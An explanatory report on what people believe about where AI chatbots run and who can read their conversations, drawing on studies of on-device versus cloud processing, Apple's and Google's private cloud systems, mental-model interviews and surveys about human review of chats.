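# What the Public Believes About Where AI Runs and Who Controls It

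## How AI services run, and how researchers study what people believe about them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them through an app or a web page, which shows little about where the computing happens, which companies handle their conversations or who can change the program. Researchers in privacy, human-computer interaction and public opinion have studied what people believe about this. Judging whether a belief is correct takes some knowledge of how the services work, and the answer is not always a simple yes or no.

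Running an AI service involves three roles. The provider is the company that trains a model or runs it as a service, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini, or Anthropic for Claude. The deployer builds a provider's model into its own product, such as a bank's help chatbot. The host owns or operates the computers the model runs on. Google fills all three roles when someone uses Gemini in Google's own app, but often the roles are split between two or three companies.

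### The path of one question

Suppose a woman types "Find me a hotel near the cancer clinic in New York for three nights in March" into a chatbot app. Her request reveals a destination and rough dates, and it strongly suggests something about somebody's health.

The app on her phone receives the text first. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that look like one on the screen. The app is the software on the phone, the assistant is the system that performs the task, and the model is the part of the assistant that turns an input into an output. If the app belongs to a deployer, the deployer's servers usually receive the text before the provider does. The deployer can store it, add instructions and choose whose model to use.

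Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the text as it crosses the internet. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind WhatsApp and Signal offer, the company that passes on the messages cannot read them either. In an ordinary chat with an AI, the company can read the text because its server is the recipient.

There the provider's software joins the new sentence to the earlier messages and to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. The model receives all of this as one long text. The model consists of weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers set during training. The computers use the weights to calculate a likely next piece of a word from the text, add that piece to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. Answering does not change the weights, so the woman's sentence can affect them only if the provider saves it and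 later uses it in training.

The computers that run an AI service may well belong to another company. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* names six cloud infrastructure companies for its business and developer products: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. Microsoft alone may process the data in 23 countries. A seventh company, Cloudflare, handles delivery from its data centre closest to the user. Anthropic also rents from several cloud companies. Its *Where are your servers located?* says that business customers' traffic may by default be routed to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia. The place where a service runs may therefore change from one question to the next. A host controls the machines and can switch them off. With enough access, it could also copy text out of their memory, though contracts, internal access rules and technical barriers normally prevent this.

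Sometimes the model's maker never gets the text. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs other companies' models for its customers in a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* describes how AWS copies each model into accounts that the maker cannot enter, so the maker receives neither the prompts nor the answers. There are now exceptions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, certain models require a setting that lets AWS keep customers' data and share it with the maker. The security analysts at Securosis wrote that AWS "broke that deal". The correct answer to a factual question in a study of beliefs can therefore change over time.

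To find the hotel, the chatbot may send a request to a connected service, here a travel company. The request may include relevant parts of the conversation and, if the chatbot's memory feature is on, facts it has saved about the user, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. The travel company then holds whatever it received under its own rules. It receives the words "cancer clinic" only if the chatbot includes them in the request.

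The service sends the answer back to the phone and commonly keeps a copy of the exchange as a chat log. According to Knodel and colleagues, companies use these logs to keep a history for the user, tailor the service to her, compile usage statistics and refine the model. They may also store the time, the type of device, the language and the region. A provider that keeps the log can run automatic checks on it or have employees or contractors read parts of it.

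### Ordinary cloud, on-device and verifiable cloud

With ordinary cloud AI, as described above, the user depends on the companies' promises, their security and the law. On-device AI runs a smaller model on the phone or laptop itself, so the question need not leave the device. The smaller model is less capable, since a phone has far less memory and computing capacity than a data centre.

Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that running AI on a device does not by itself make it private. They work for Google, which sells on-device AI. In their account, local processing determines only where the computing happens. A meeting assistant on a laptop can still combine calendar entries, emails and drafts, infer something that appears in none of them, store it, and later include it in an outgoing message. Someone who shares the unlocked laptop, or an employer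 who manages it, may be able to read what the assistant has stored.

Phones also run some AI features on the device and others in the cloud. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software behind Apple's AI features to see which of them used the cloud. On the version of macOS they tested, proofreading, rewriting and custom emoji ran on the computer, while summaries and suggested email replies used a server. The software made the choice without telling the user, and they found no setting that would keep everything local. On Google's Pixel phones, the suggestions in a feature called Magic Cue and the summaries in the Recorder app use cloud models, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Owners can find these requests in the phone's network log, but few are likely to open it.

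The servers behind these features use a third arrangement, meant to give cloud processing some of the privacy of processing on a phone. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are too slow for this purpose by many orders of magnitude. The model therefore has to work on readable text, so Apple and Google let the server read the text and try to restrict everything else that could happen to it.

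The designs share the same basic steps. The server processes the request inside a protected area, which Knodel and colleagues compare to a lockbox. Neither the rest of the machine nor the operator's own administrators should be able to see inside. The hardware issues a signed statement of exactly which software is running there, a step engineers call remote attestation. The system releases the text to that software only if it is on an approved list. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and anonymous tokens show that the request comes from an authorized device without revealing whose it is. After answering, the server discards the text.

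Apple's version is Private Cloud Compute. The user's device checks the attestation, and Apple publishes the server software as finished programs for outside researchers to examine. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol. But Apple has released only part of the source code, and researchers cannot rebuild the programs from it to confirm that the two match. The team also found that tokens meant for a single request worked between two and five times, and that the servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published code. None of this gave them access to anyone's requests. Apple has fixed a separate flaw, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), that might have let an attacker with a privileged position on the network obtain sensitive information.

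In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would run on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, while Apple alone approves the software. An iPhone owner who thinks "Apple has my question" could be right about who controls the software but wrong about whose data center the question is in.

Google's counterpart is Private AI Compute, and *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that nobody but the user can access the data, not even Google. Anderson and colleagues, consultants at the security firm NCC Group whom Google hired to examine the system, found strong protection against a rogue employee, but judged that outsiders would not get the data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". In their view, Google unavoidably keeps that power because it designs the chips and runs the central gatekeeper that checks the attestations. When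 the system launched in November 2025, Google published digital fingerprints of the server programs but was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Apple lets outsiders verify more than Google did at launch, but users of either system still have to trust whoever makes the hardware.

### What control of the weights allows

A provider that runs its own model can change it for every user at once. It can edit the system prompt, which changes the model's behaviour quickly without changing its weights, or change the weights through further training. It can also direct requests to a different version under the same product name, or withdraw the model. Users install nothing when this happens and may receive no notice. A deployer has less control. It can rewrite its own instructions, switch to another model or close its chatbot, but it can retrain the provider's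 model only as far as the provider allows.

A company loses this control when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without an internet connection, write a new system prompt, or retrain it, even to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The company can forbid some uses in a licence and release a better version, but it cannot repair the copies or switch them off, and it does not receive people's conversations with them.

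A phone's owner does not necessarily control a model that runs on it, since the manufacturer usually decides what the model may do and replaces it through updates. Anyone who uses a published model through a website still sends their words to whoever runs the website.

### How researchers find out what people believe

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system operates. Whether or not it is accurate, it guides what the person expects of the system and how they use it. Security researchers borrowed the idea from psychology to explain behaviour that looked careless. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Rick Wash's study of home computer users, which identified eight folk models, four about viruses and four about hackers. Someone who believes that hackers target only the rich has what seems to her a good reason not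 to take precautions.

Such pictures are hard to put into words, so interviewers often ask people to draw them. Wang and colleagues interviewed 21 adults who had used chatbots before. Each began to book a New York hotel with both ChatGPT and Gemini, in varying order, using scripted requests and invented personal details. The researchers stopped the booking just before the end and showed a picture of a successful confirmation. Participants then drew where they thought the information had gone, explaining their drawings as they made them. This method can reveal beliefs that researchers would not have thought to ask about, along with the reasoning behind them. However, people who have never wondered where their data goes will still draw something when asked, so a drawing may show an idea formed during the interview rather than an existing belief.

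Twenty interviews can show that a belief exists, because one clear case is enough, and they are fairly likely to turn up beliefs that are not rare. If a share *p* of the population holds a belief, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people holds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a belief that one person in ten holds, 21 interviews give a chance of about 89%. But so few interviews can't estimate the share precisely. If 5 of 21 people (24%) express a belief, the 95% confidence interval for the population runs from about 8% to 47%. These calculations also assume a random sample, whereas Wang and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, public libraries, the classified-advertising site Craigslist and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. More interviews from the same places would narrow the interval but would not make the sample more representative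 of the public.

Representative surveys estimate how many people hold a given belief. Researchers select or weight a large sample to resemble the population and ask everyone the same fixed-choice questions, sometimes as a quiz with correct answers. With 1,000 respondents, a result of 24% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. Some correct answers are guesses. On a question with four options and no "don't know", about a quarter of the people who don't know the answer will guess it correctly. If 40% choose the right answer, perhaps only 20% know it, because a quarter of the remaining 80% would account for the other 20 points. A quiz also measures only the beliefs it lists, which is one reason to interview people first. Each question also needs a settled answer. "Does your phone send your text to the cloud?" has none for an iPhone owner who proofreads one email and summarises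 the next, because the phone may handle one task itself and send the other to the cloud.

Surveys can show that people with a certain belief also trust chatbots less, but this alone does not show that the belief is the cause. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may be more likely to assume that their employees read everything. Factorial vignettes address this problem by randomly varying the details of a short story. A respondent might read that a chatbot user mentions either a headache or a plan to hurt a neighbour, that either a program or an employee checks the conversation, and that the purpose is either safety or advertising. Two versions of each of the three details make eight stories. Because respondents are assigned to stories at random, the average difference in approval between the "employee" and "program" stories estimates the effect of that one detail.

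However, the effect is on how people judge a story, and they may act differently when the conversation is their own. A vignette also gives respondents the facts that a study of beliefs would ask about. Respondents who object to an employee reading the chat have shown what they think of the practice, but they may not have known before reading the story that it could happen to them.

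## Where people think AI runs

When someone asks ChatGPT a question, computers work out the answer in a data centre, a building full of servers that may be in another state or country. Most people in the United States and Britain have heard of data centres, but fewer connect them with the chatbot on their phone.

### What people know about data centres

The best figures for the United States come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*, a nationally representative survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026. A quarter had heard or read a lot about data centres, half had heard a little, and a quarter had heard nothing. Men, college graduates and people in upper-income households were more likely than others to have heard a lot.

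For *Does Not Compute* (2026), SEC Newgate surveyed 1,507 people in March 2026, in a sample whose make-up matched the UK population. Only 14% had never heard of data centres, but 89%, including that 14%, said they knew little or nothing about them. The 1,292 people who had heard of data centres then saw a list of services and picked the ones that store information there. Cloud storage came first with 69%, followed by AI services such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini with 63%. About half picked online banking, and 44% picked streaming. If those who had never heard of data centres count as not knowing, about 54% of the whole sample linked AI with data centres. Some of them may have been guessing. Every service on the list uses data centres, so anyone who ticked them all out of a vague sense that everything is "in the cloud" would have been right.

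Reach3 Insights' *What Americans Think About AI and the Data Centers Powering It* reports the opposite order in the United States. Of its respondents, 71% knew that AI requires data centres, compared with 49% for cloud file storage, 41% for social media and 29% for messaging apps. Reach3, a market research firm, surveyed people in ZIP codes that already had large data centres or might get one, so the results do not represent the country. Its summary gives neither the number of respondents nor the dates of the survey. Local arguments and votes over new data centres may not explain why AI came first, because only about a third of those who lived amid such a debate knew of it. The wording may matter more. SEC Newgate asked which services *store information* in data centres, which brings storage to mind, while Reach3 describes services that *require* them.

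Even the share of people who recognise the term is uncertain. In a poll of 2,000 UK consumers for Telehouse, 51% had never heard of it, according to Computer Weekly's *Telehouse research highlights UK knowledge gap about what datacentres do*. That is more than three times SEC Newgate's figure. Both companies have an interest in the subject. Telehouse runs data centres, and SEC Newgate is an advocate for data centre developers, according to the trade magazine Construction Management.

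That interest matters when interpreting one of SEC Newgate's results. After the firm gave respondents a fact sheet about what data centres do, the share with a positive view rose from 35% to 61%. The 35% excludes people who had never heard of data centres, and there was no comparison group that read something else. In Pew's data, however, 67% of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The content of what people hear about data centres probably affects their views more than the amount they hear.

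These figures don't establish where people think their own questions go. Companies also use data centres to train models, so a person could know that AI requires data centres and still believe that the finished program runs inside the app. One person in an interview study thought the AI was on the phone but not on the laptop. A better survey would ask respondents which computer works out the reply when they press "send", and whether the app would still answer without an internet connection.

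### Models that run on the phone

Sometimes a model does run on the phone, and people may not expect it to. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) showed 21 US adults two image models that run inside the TikTok and Instagram apps. The researchers had reverse-engineered the apps to access the models. They recruited participants through a university's email list and interviewed them in the summer of 2024. Of the 21 participants, 19 had a degree.

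TikTok's model started as soon as a user opened the app's camera. It received every frame, even if the user had not chosen a filter or started recording, and estimated the person's age and gender. Instagram's model started when a user selected a photo for a Reel, a short video post, even if the user never posted it. The model scored the photo for more than 500 concepts, many with no obvious connection to the picture.

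Before showing participants the models, the researchers gave them a short lesson in how computers recognise images. They then demonstrated four moments in Instagram and asked when AI was running: when opening a photo, editing it, applying a face filter, or after posting. Ten people chose all four. The other 11 chose only some, and just one of them included opening a photo, the option closest to when Instagram's model ran. Even people who chose all four thought AI was unlikely to run at that moment. None of the options quite described TikTok's model, which was running before anyone picked a filter or took a picture.

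One man ruled out the possibility that the app analysed a photo when he opened it, because the photo was still on his device. "It's still not posted and they won't receive the data from me," he said. He assumed that the company received nothing from his phone until he pressed "post". This used to be a reasonable assumption because, as West and colleagues point out, apps until recently analysed images mainly on servers, after they were uploaded. His understanding was out of date, but he would have seen nothing on the screen to indicate this.

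The researchers did not know what happened to the models' results, and told participants so. They also discussed with participants what it would mean if the processing stayed on the phone. Of the eleven people who reacted clearly, five said that local processing would change their attitude and six said that it would not. One participant had been angry that the apps used "the technology that I own" without consent. After hearing more about local processing, this person called the practice "a little less malicious" but still expected the app to use the results for advertising. The man who trusted the "post" button was content with analysis that never left the device, partly because he assumed that companies have to obey the law.

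The sceptics reasoned from how the companies make money. One said that Instagram is free, so it must be collecting data and earning something from it. Another said that TikTok and Instagram could claim that everything stayed on the phone, but added, "I tend to not believe that". These people should not be counted as misinformed, because a model can run on the phone and the app can then send its results to the company. West and colleagues could not rule this out, because both apps have protections that stopped the researchers from tracing the results any further.

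Two weeks after the last interview, 17 participants answered a follow-up survey, and eight of them said they had changed their behaviour. One had blocked TikTok's access to her camera and microphone, and others used the apps less. These changes were self-reported, and the study had no comparison group that did not receive the demonstration.

West and colleagues conclude that participants distrusted the apps' owners rather than the models. The sceptics' answers also fit a stronger claim, that people judge the company and pay little attention to where the AI runs. The other five participants' answers do not, because they softened towards the same two companies once they learned where the computing happened. Participants' preferences between the apps also fit the claim poorly. Ten preferred TikTok's model and seven preferred Instagram's, mostly because of what the models did. They found TikTok's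 creepy because it ran without notice, while Instagram's collected more than they could make sense of. Place cannot explain these preferences either, since both models ran on the phone.

A second study looks at AI outside the advertising business. In *I know my data doesn't leave my phone*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a scam-call detector at KAIST, a South Korean technical university. Thirty South Koreans aged 19 to 53 installed the prototype on their own Android phones. One model turned speech into text, and another judged whether the text resembled a scam. The models ran on only 15 of the phones, so that the researchers could compare the two groups and see whether the AI made phones annoyingly slow or hot. Mostly it did not. Android does not let such apps record calls, so the models processed a stored recording and never anyone's private calls. The participants took staged calls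 made up of ordinary conversation.

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the participants in groups. They explained in detail that the detector runs on the phone, then asked whether people would install it or recommend it. Thirteen thought it would work against scams, and seven of those wanted it for themselves. Seventeen would recommend it to people at greater risk, such as elderly parents. Five raised privacy concerns despite the explanation, and three of the five described unease. One person said, "if I exaggerate a bit, it might feel like being wiretapped." The paper's title combines this feeling with the knowledge that the data stays on the phone, but in the results, different people made the two remarks.

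Park and colleagues suspect that the five had not fully grasped what "on-device" means, but the quotations they report only weakly support this. One of the five said they knew the app only converted calls to text "on my phone", which is correct, and still did not want it. Another said that turning a private call into text might not be a problem but "still feels unpleasant". Both seem to have understood how the app worked and disliked having a program listen to a call at all. If so, telling users that processing is local, as the researchers propose, would not address their objection.

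It is also hard to blame the company, because the detector came from a university laboratory and its builders explained it in person, though participants may have been imagining a commercial version. No participant heard that the detector sent calls to a server, so there is no way to know how many more than five would have objected to that.

Park and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which smart speaker owners also compared shopping recommendations based on what the speaker had heard to being wiretapped. People made the same complaint about the scam detector even though, unlike the speakers, it did not send data to a company. Where AI runs seems to matter more when the data is less personal. In another study they cite, people worried less about sharing readings from a phone's sensors with on-device AI than with a remote system.

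So people consider more than which company is involved. Whether users believe that their data stays on the phone depends partly on who tells them, because hardly anyone can check. If they do believe it, the place can matter to them, as it did to five of West's participants. Some people object to the listening itself, whoever does it and wherever it happens. To measure how much each of these matters, researchers would have to vary the place, the company and the kind of data independently and at random, which neither study did.

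### Taking "local" for a guarantee

The opposite mistake is to assume that information is private because the model runs on the device. Chung and Badhe, who examined AI built into operating systems, give several reasons why it may not be.

Apple and Google both let other companies' apps send text to a model built into the phone. According to Google's documentation, each app's requests are kept separate and are not retained. But a phone maker's promise about the model does not cover the app, which has both the text and the model's answer and may store either one or upload it to its own servers.

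Recall, a feature of Microsoft's Windows, takes snapshots of the screen so that users can search for something they saw earlier. The computer can also produce a transcript, an index entry and a summary from each snapshot, and deleting the snapshot removes the information only if these are deleted too. Microsoft says Recall stores and analyses snapshots without cloud processing. However, related functions, including feedback reports with screenshots and the Copilot assistant, handle data separately, and some may send it elsewhere.

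For some people, a searchable record on a laptop could be more dangerous than a question that a distant server answers and discards. Chung and Badhe mention survivors of domestic abuse whose partners can search the history on a shared device. Journalists, doctors and lawyers may face legal orders to hand over what a device has stored.

Chung and Badhe rated four systems from public documents: Apple's on-device model, Apple's private cloud, Google's model for Android phones, and Recall. The documents left too much unclear for them to rate any of the four on how it controls the passing of data to other tools or servers and tells users about it. They did not test the software or interview users, so their paper explains why the belief would be mistaken but not how many people hold it. West's participant who relied on the "post" button comes close to holding it, but he is one person.

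Local processing still has value. Knodel and colleagues, who studied AI features in encrypted messaging apps, recommend processing messages on the user's device wherever possible. A model on a company's server would normally need access to the unencrypted messages, giving the server operator an opportunity to read what encryption is meant to keep private. Running the model on the phone removes that opportunity.

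### The country of the server and the nationality of the company

When the model runs in a data centre, the building's location determines which country's authorities can most easily access the machines. The company's nationality also matters, because a government can pressure a company based in its country even when the servers are abroad. Someone who is uneasy about "Chinese AI" may be thinking of the servers' location or the company's nationality.

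The company that runs a model may not be the one that made it. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so an American company can run them without sending DeepSeek anyone's words. The answers can also depend on who hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, compares answers to 100 questions on topics that are sensitive in China. Answers from the released version of DeepSeek-R1 differed consistently from those of a set of mostly Western models, while answers from the version on Amazon's cloud did not. This measures only how far the answers differ from those of other models, which may themselves be wrong.

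For *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) described an invented AI app called Smart-Scan to 890 Americans and 844 Europeans from the research platform Prolific in April 2024. The app would read users' email to help them write better messages. The researchers randomly varied whether participants read that the data would be stored on servers in the European Union, the United States or Hong Kong, whether the app was on by default, and how much the description said about privacy risks.

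The server location made a detectable difference, but the default and the warning did not. Willingness to use the app was 8 to 11 percentage points higher with servers in the EU than with servers in Hong Kong. A server in the participant's own part of the world added another 4 to 6 points. In separate estimates for the two groups, this home advantage was statistically significant only for the Americans.

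Because the researchers assigned the locations at random, the difference between the EU and Hong Kong is an effect of what people read, but the reason for that effect is less clear. Brandimarte and colleagues used location to stand for the law that protects the data, and they attribute the difference to the EU's strict privacy rules. Participants may also have been thinking of China's government, or have found Hong Kong less familiar. The experiment did not vary the nationality of the company behind Smart-Scan, and some participants may have taken a server in Hong Kong as a sign that the company was Chinese and reacted to that rather than to the location itself.

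The effect of location was also small compared with the differences between people. Participants who wanted strong data protection or worried about AI in general were less willing to use the app, while those more inclined to take risks or trust others were more willing. Adding these attitudes to the statistical model raised its R² from at most 0.06 to 0.30. However, the attitudes were only correlated with willingness to use the app, whereas location was randomly assigned.

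Other research finds less concern about countries. *Do people around the world care where their data are stored?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2025), an older study of personal data in general, used choice experiments in seven countries to estimate how much people value keeping their data in their own country. It found only modest evidence that people place any extra value on this, for data ranging from health and finances to taste in music. In a vignette study of the monitoring of AI conversations, the country of the person or organization receiving the information had no detectable effect. People may care about location mainly when a description mentions it and a particular alternative looks bad, and users of real chatbots seldom learn the location.

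There is less evidence on the company's nationality, and it does not separate the effect of nationality from other differences between products. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025 who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. Participants rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on a five-point scale, once for competence and reliability and once for emotional trust, such as willingness to share feelings with the chatbot. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on competence (3.58 to 3.50) and had a larger lead on emotional trust (3.44 to 3.18).

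DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT depended on how much people trusted the Chinese government to manage AI. Among those with low trust, the two chatbots scored almost the same on competence (3.36 for DeepSeek and 3.38 for ChatGPT). Among those with high trust, DeepSeek led by 3.81 to 3.62 on competence, and by more than twice that margin on emotional trust. This fits the idea that people extend their opinion of a government to the companies under it. But the chatbots also differ in how well they handle Chinese and how easily people in China can reach them, since ChatGPT users there have to get around official restrictions. Respondents were not asked where they thought the servers were, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether they preferred DeepSeek because it was Chinese or because their data would stay in China.

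In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) found that only 44.5% of 1,999 American users of AI assistants had heard of DeepSeek in June 2026, and fewer than 10% had used it in the previous month. Many Americans who give an opinion of DeepSeek in a poll may therefore be reacting to the word "Chinese" in the question.

Zou's respondents also trusted some American companies more than others. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, and among those who ranked both ChatGPT and Gemini, 60% put ChatGPT higher. Nationality cannot explain these gaps. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that people judge the individual company, although Zou did not ask where the servers were.

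People can also want AI infrastructure in their own country for reasons that have little to do with their own chats. In SEC Newgate's survey, 83% agreed that it is critical for the UK to have the capacity to store and process data at home. The figure is probably higher because respondents saw the statement in a list of the benefits of data centres, after reading a fact sheet which explained that the government had classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. Conjointly, a market research firm, surveyed 1,088 Australians in July 2026 and found that 27% supported new data centres in their country. The most common reason among supporters was keeping data onshore, which 65% cited. If those supporters are the same 27%, about 18% of the whole sample gave this reason.

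Support for national hosting also doesn't show who people think should own the machines. An American company's data centre outside London would give the UK the capacity that 83% called critical. Presumably some of those people would be satisfied with that, and others would want a British company to run it. Both groups would count as agreeing on SEC Newgate's question.

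## Who people think receives and can read their conversations

The company that runs a chatbot normally receives everything its users type, wherever the servers are. Many users leave that company out when they explain where their words go. Others include it but treat the chatbot as a separate party that keeps its own records.

### Four pictures of a hotel booking

Wang and colleagues had 21 participants draw the path of a hotel booking, then sorted the drawings into four mental models. The chatbot has a different role in each. In the table, "parent company" means Google for Gemini and OpenAI for ChatGPT, and "travel service" means Google Hotels for Gemini and Expedia for ChatGPT.

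| Model | Path of the data | Trust | People, Gemini | People, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | User → chatbot → parent company | Trust in the parent company does not extend to the chatbot | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | User → chatbot → parent company → travel service | Trust in the parent company extends to the chatbot, though the two are separate | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | User → parent company and chatbot as one → travel service, if any | Trust in the parent company is trust in the chatbot | 4 | 0 |
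| Agent | User → chatbot → travel service | The parent company plays no part | 9 | 21 |

One man with the Key Player model thought Google had stricter rules for personal data than Gemini. He guessed that his details had gone into a separate database that "might be more secure". A student with the same model drew the servers as two rectangles of different sizes, with Gemini dominant and Google subordinate. In the Medium model, Gemini is only a window through which Google collects the request, and Google deals with the hotel. A man with the Representation model left Google out of his drawing because he considered Gemini and Google "one and the same". An IT manager with the Agent model listed each message between Gemini and Google Hotels and mentioned the payment processor, but gave Google itself no role.

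Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate. For Gemini, the Representation model is closest to correct about who receives the words. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google provides the service, so Gemini is not a separate party with its own files and looser rules. The Agent model is also less wrong about Gemini than it looks, because Google Hotels belongs to Google.

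For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew their words going from the chatbot to Expedia and left out OpenAI. Taken literally, the drawings are wrong, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT and receives the text. But some participants may have used "ChatGPT" to mean the company too, since many people probably know ChatGPT better than OpenAI. Google, by contrast, was a household name long before it had a chatbot. The drawings alone don't show whether participants forgot the company or called it by its product's name.

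### Why Gemini worried people more

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, and five had concerns about ChatGPT. One passage in the paper gives 14 of 15 for Gemini, but the table of individual answers shows 20 of 21. Sixteen people worried only about Gemini, one worried only about ChatGPT, and four worried about both. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even in so small a group. If the 17 people who worried about just one chatbot had been equally likely to pick either, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 3,000 tries.

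Wang and colleagues attribute this result to what people could see. In ChatGPT, the Expedia logo showed that another company was handling the search, and many participants already knew Expedia. They argue that this gave everyone the same simple picture, which led to more trust. Gemini displayed a Google Hotels icon, but most participants overlooked it because they considered it part of Google. The man who hoped for a more secure database said he knew what happened when he accepted cookies on a website, but that Gemini put his information in a "black box". The result surprised the researchers because earlier privacy studies had generally found more trust in a company's own services than in outside ones.

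The individual answers do not support the idea that people's mental model of a chatbot determines how much they trust it. Nine people held the Agent model for both chatbots, yet eight of them had concerns about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. The model also made little difference to whether people worried about Gemini, since eight of the nine people with the Agent model and all 12 of the others did. The clarity of a person's model may have mattered more than its type, but the researchers did not measure clarity.

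The chatbots differed in other ways that could account for the gap. One participant refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, and another expected Google to use her data "to sell us more stuff". A third was fairly relaxed about paying through Gemini because she already knew Google. All three held the Representation model, in which a person's opinion of the company, good or bad, carries over to the chatbot. ChatGPT also could not complete a booking itself and sent people to Expedia. Six participants thought ChatGPT needed no privacy notice because they felt it had not asked for anything sensitive. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to see the same chatbot with or without a partner's logo, and under one company's name or another's.

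The products have also changed. Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini during the interviews, and by the time the researchers submitted the paper, both chatbots had stopped asking for financial information. The expectation about advertising now fits ChatGPT better than Gemini. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and would announce any change. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to use personal data, including what people type, to personalise ads for Free and Go users, subject to their settings. If researchers repeated the study today, participants might not find Gemini the more worrying of the two.

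### Whether employees and contractors read the chats

Drawings show which parties people think of, but not whether they expect anyone there to read their conversations. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) asked about this in *Hoovered up as a data point*, a survey of 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers, one of whom works for Google, recruited through Prolific without mentioning privacy, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. All but one participant had used ChatGPT, and about 70% had a degree.

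Participants read ten short scenarios. For each, they said whether they had heard of such a thing before, whether they thought it was possible, and how much it concerned them. Five of the scenarios are about what happens to chats once the company has them.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Thought it possible | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 76% | 99% | 9% |
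| A model retains information after someone deletes the original | 52% | 98% | 30% |
| The company's staff read a user's chats | 40% | 91% | 25% |
| The authorities use someone's chats as evidence | 46% | 93% | 29% |
| Advertisers buy insights about a user's health drawn from chats | 39% | 92% | 52% |

In the survey, 91% of respondents accepted that staff could read chats, but only two in five had heard of it. People easily agree that something is possible once a survey has described it, so the 91% probably includes many who had never thought about it. The share who already assumed that staff read chats is unknown.

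People who assumed that humans might read their Gemini chats were right. Google tells users that human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of chats to improve its services. It asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. If a user turns off a setting called Keep Activity, reviewers no longer read future chats to improve services, but people may still read them to protect Google, its users or the public.

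OpenAI is less direct, and the parts of its privacy policy on how it uses and discloses data cover training, monitoring and outside vendors without mentioning human readers. In September 2026, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts, some containing sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, added that Europe's top court had ruled the year before that the company collecting personal data must inform users. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the reviewers see anonymised conversations, though OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain. Separating a chat from an account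 does not by itself remove a name or an illness the user typed.

More people may have heard of human review since those reports. Malki and colleagues did their survey before the reports came out. The interviews in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also predate them. They took place in August and September 2024 with 21 Americans who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. Seventeen had only vague ideas of how the company might store or use what they told it. One woman felt that "no one's really using it" and that the chatbot was just a place to express herself. Another thought that researchers had access to her conversations and used them elsewhere. A third participant, who had helped to train AI systems, described companies combining chats into large datasets, removing the names and training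 on the result.

Thirteen of the 21 feared that employers, insurers or other outsiders could get hold of their chats. OpenAI's policy allows administrators of a ChatGPT business account to access what its members type, but gives employers no such access to personal accounts. An employer may therefore be able to find out that an employee asked about depression on a work account. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can manage some settings and receive alerts about serious safety concerns, but they cannot open the conversations.

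People can also distrust a company without knowing what it does. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 US chatbot users, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Confidence that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly averaged 1.98, which fits a separate finding that ChatGPT users on average doubt their chats will stay private. On average, participants did not feel well informed (2.30), and most did not regularly read privacy policies (2.38). Those who used chatbots several times a day felt better informed and saw more risk.

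Gumusel and colleagues recruited participants through social media, friends and colleagues. About 61% were between 18 and 34, so the averages do not describe Americans in general. The questions also measured attitudes rather than knowledge. Someone who gave the lowest score for confidence might have been thinking of hackers, without considering that a contractor could be reading the chat.

### Deleting a chat and opting out of training

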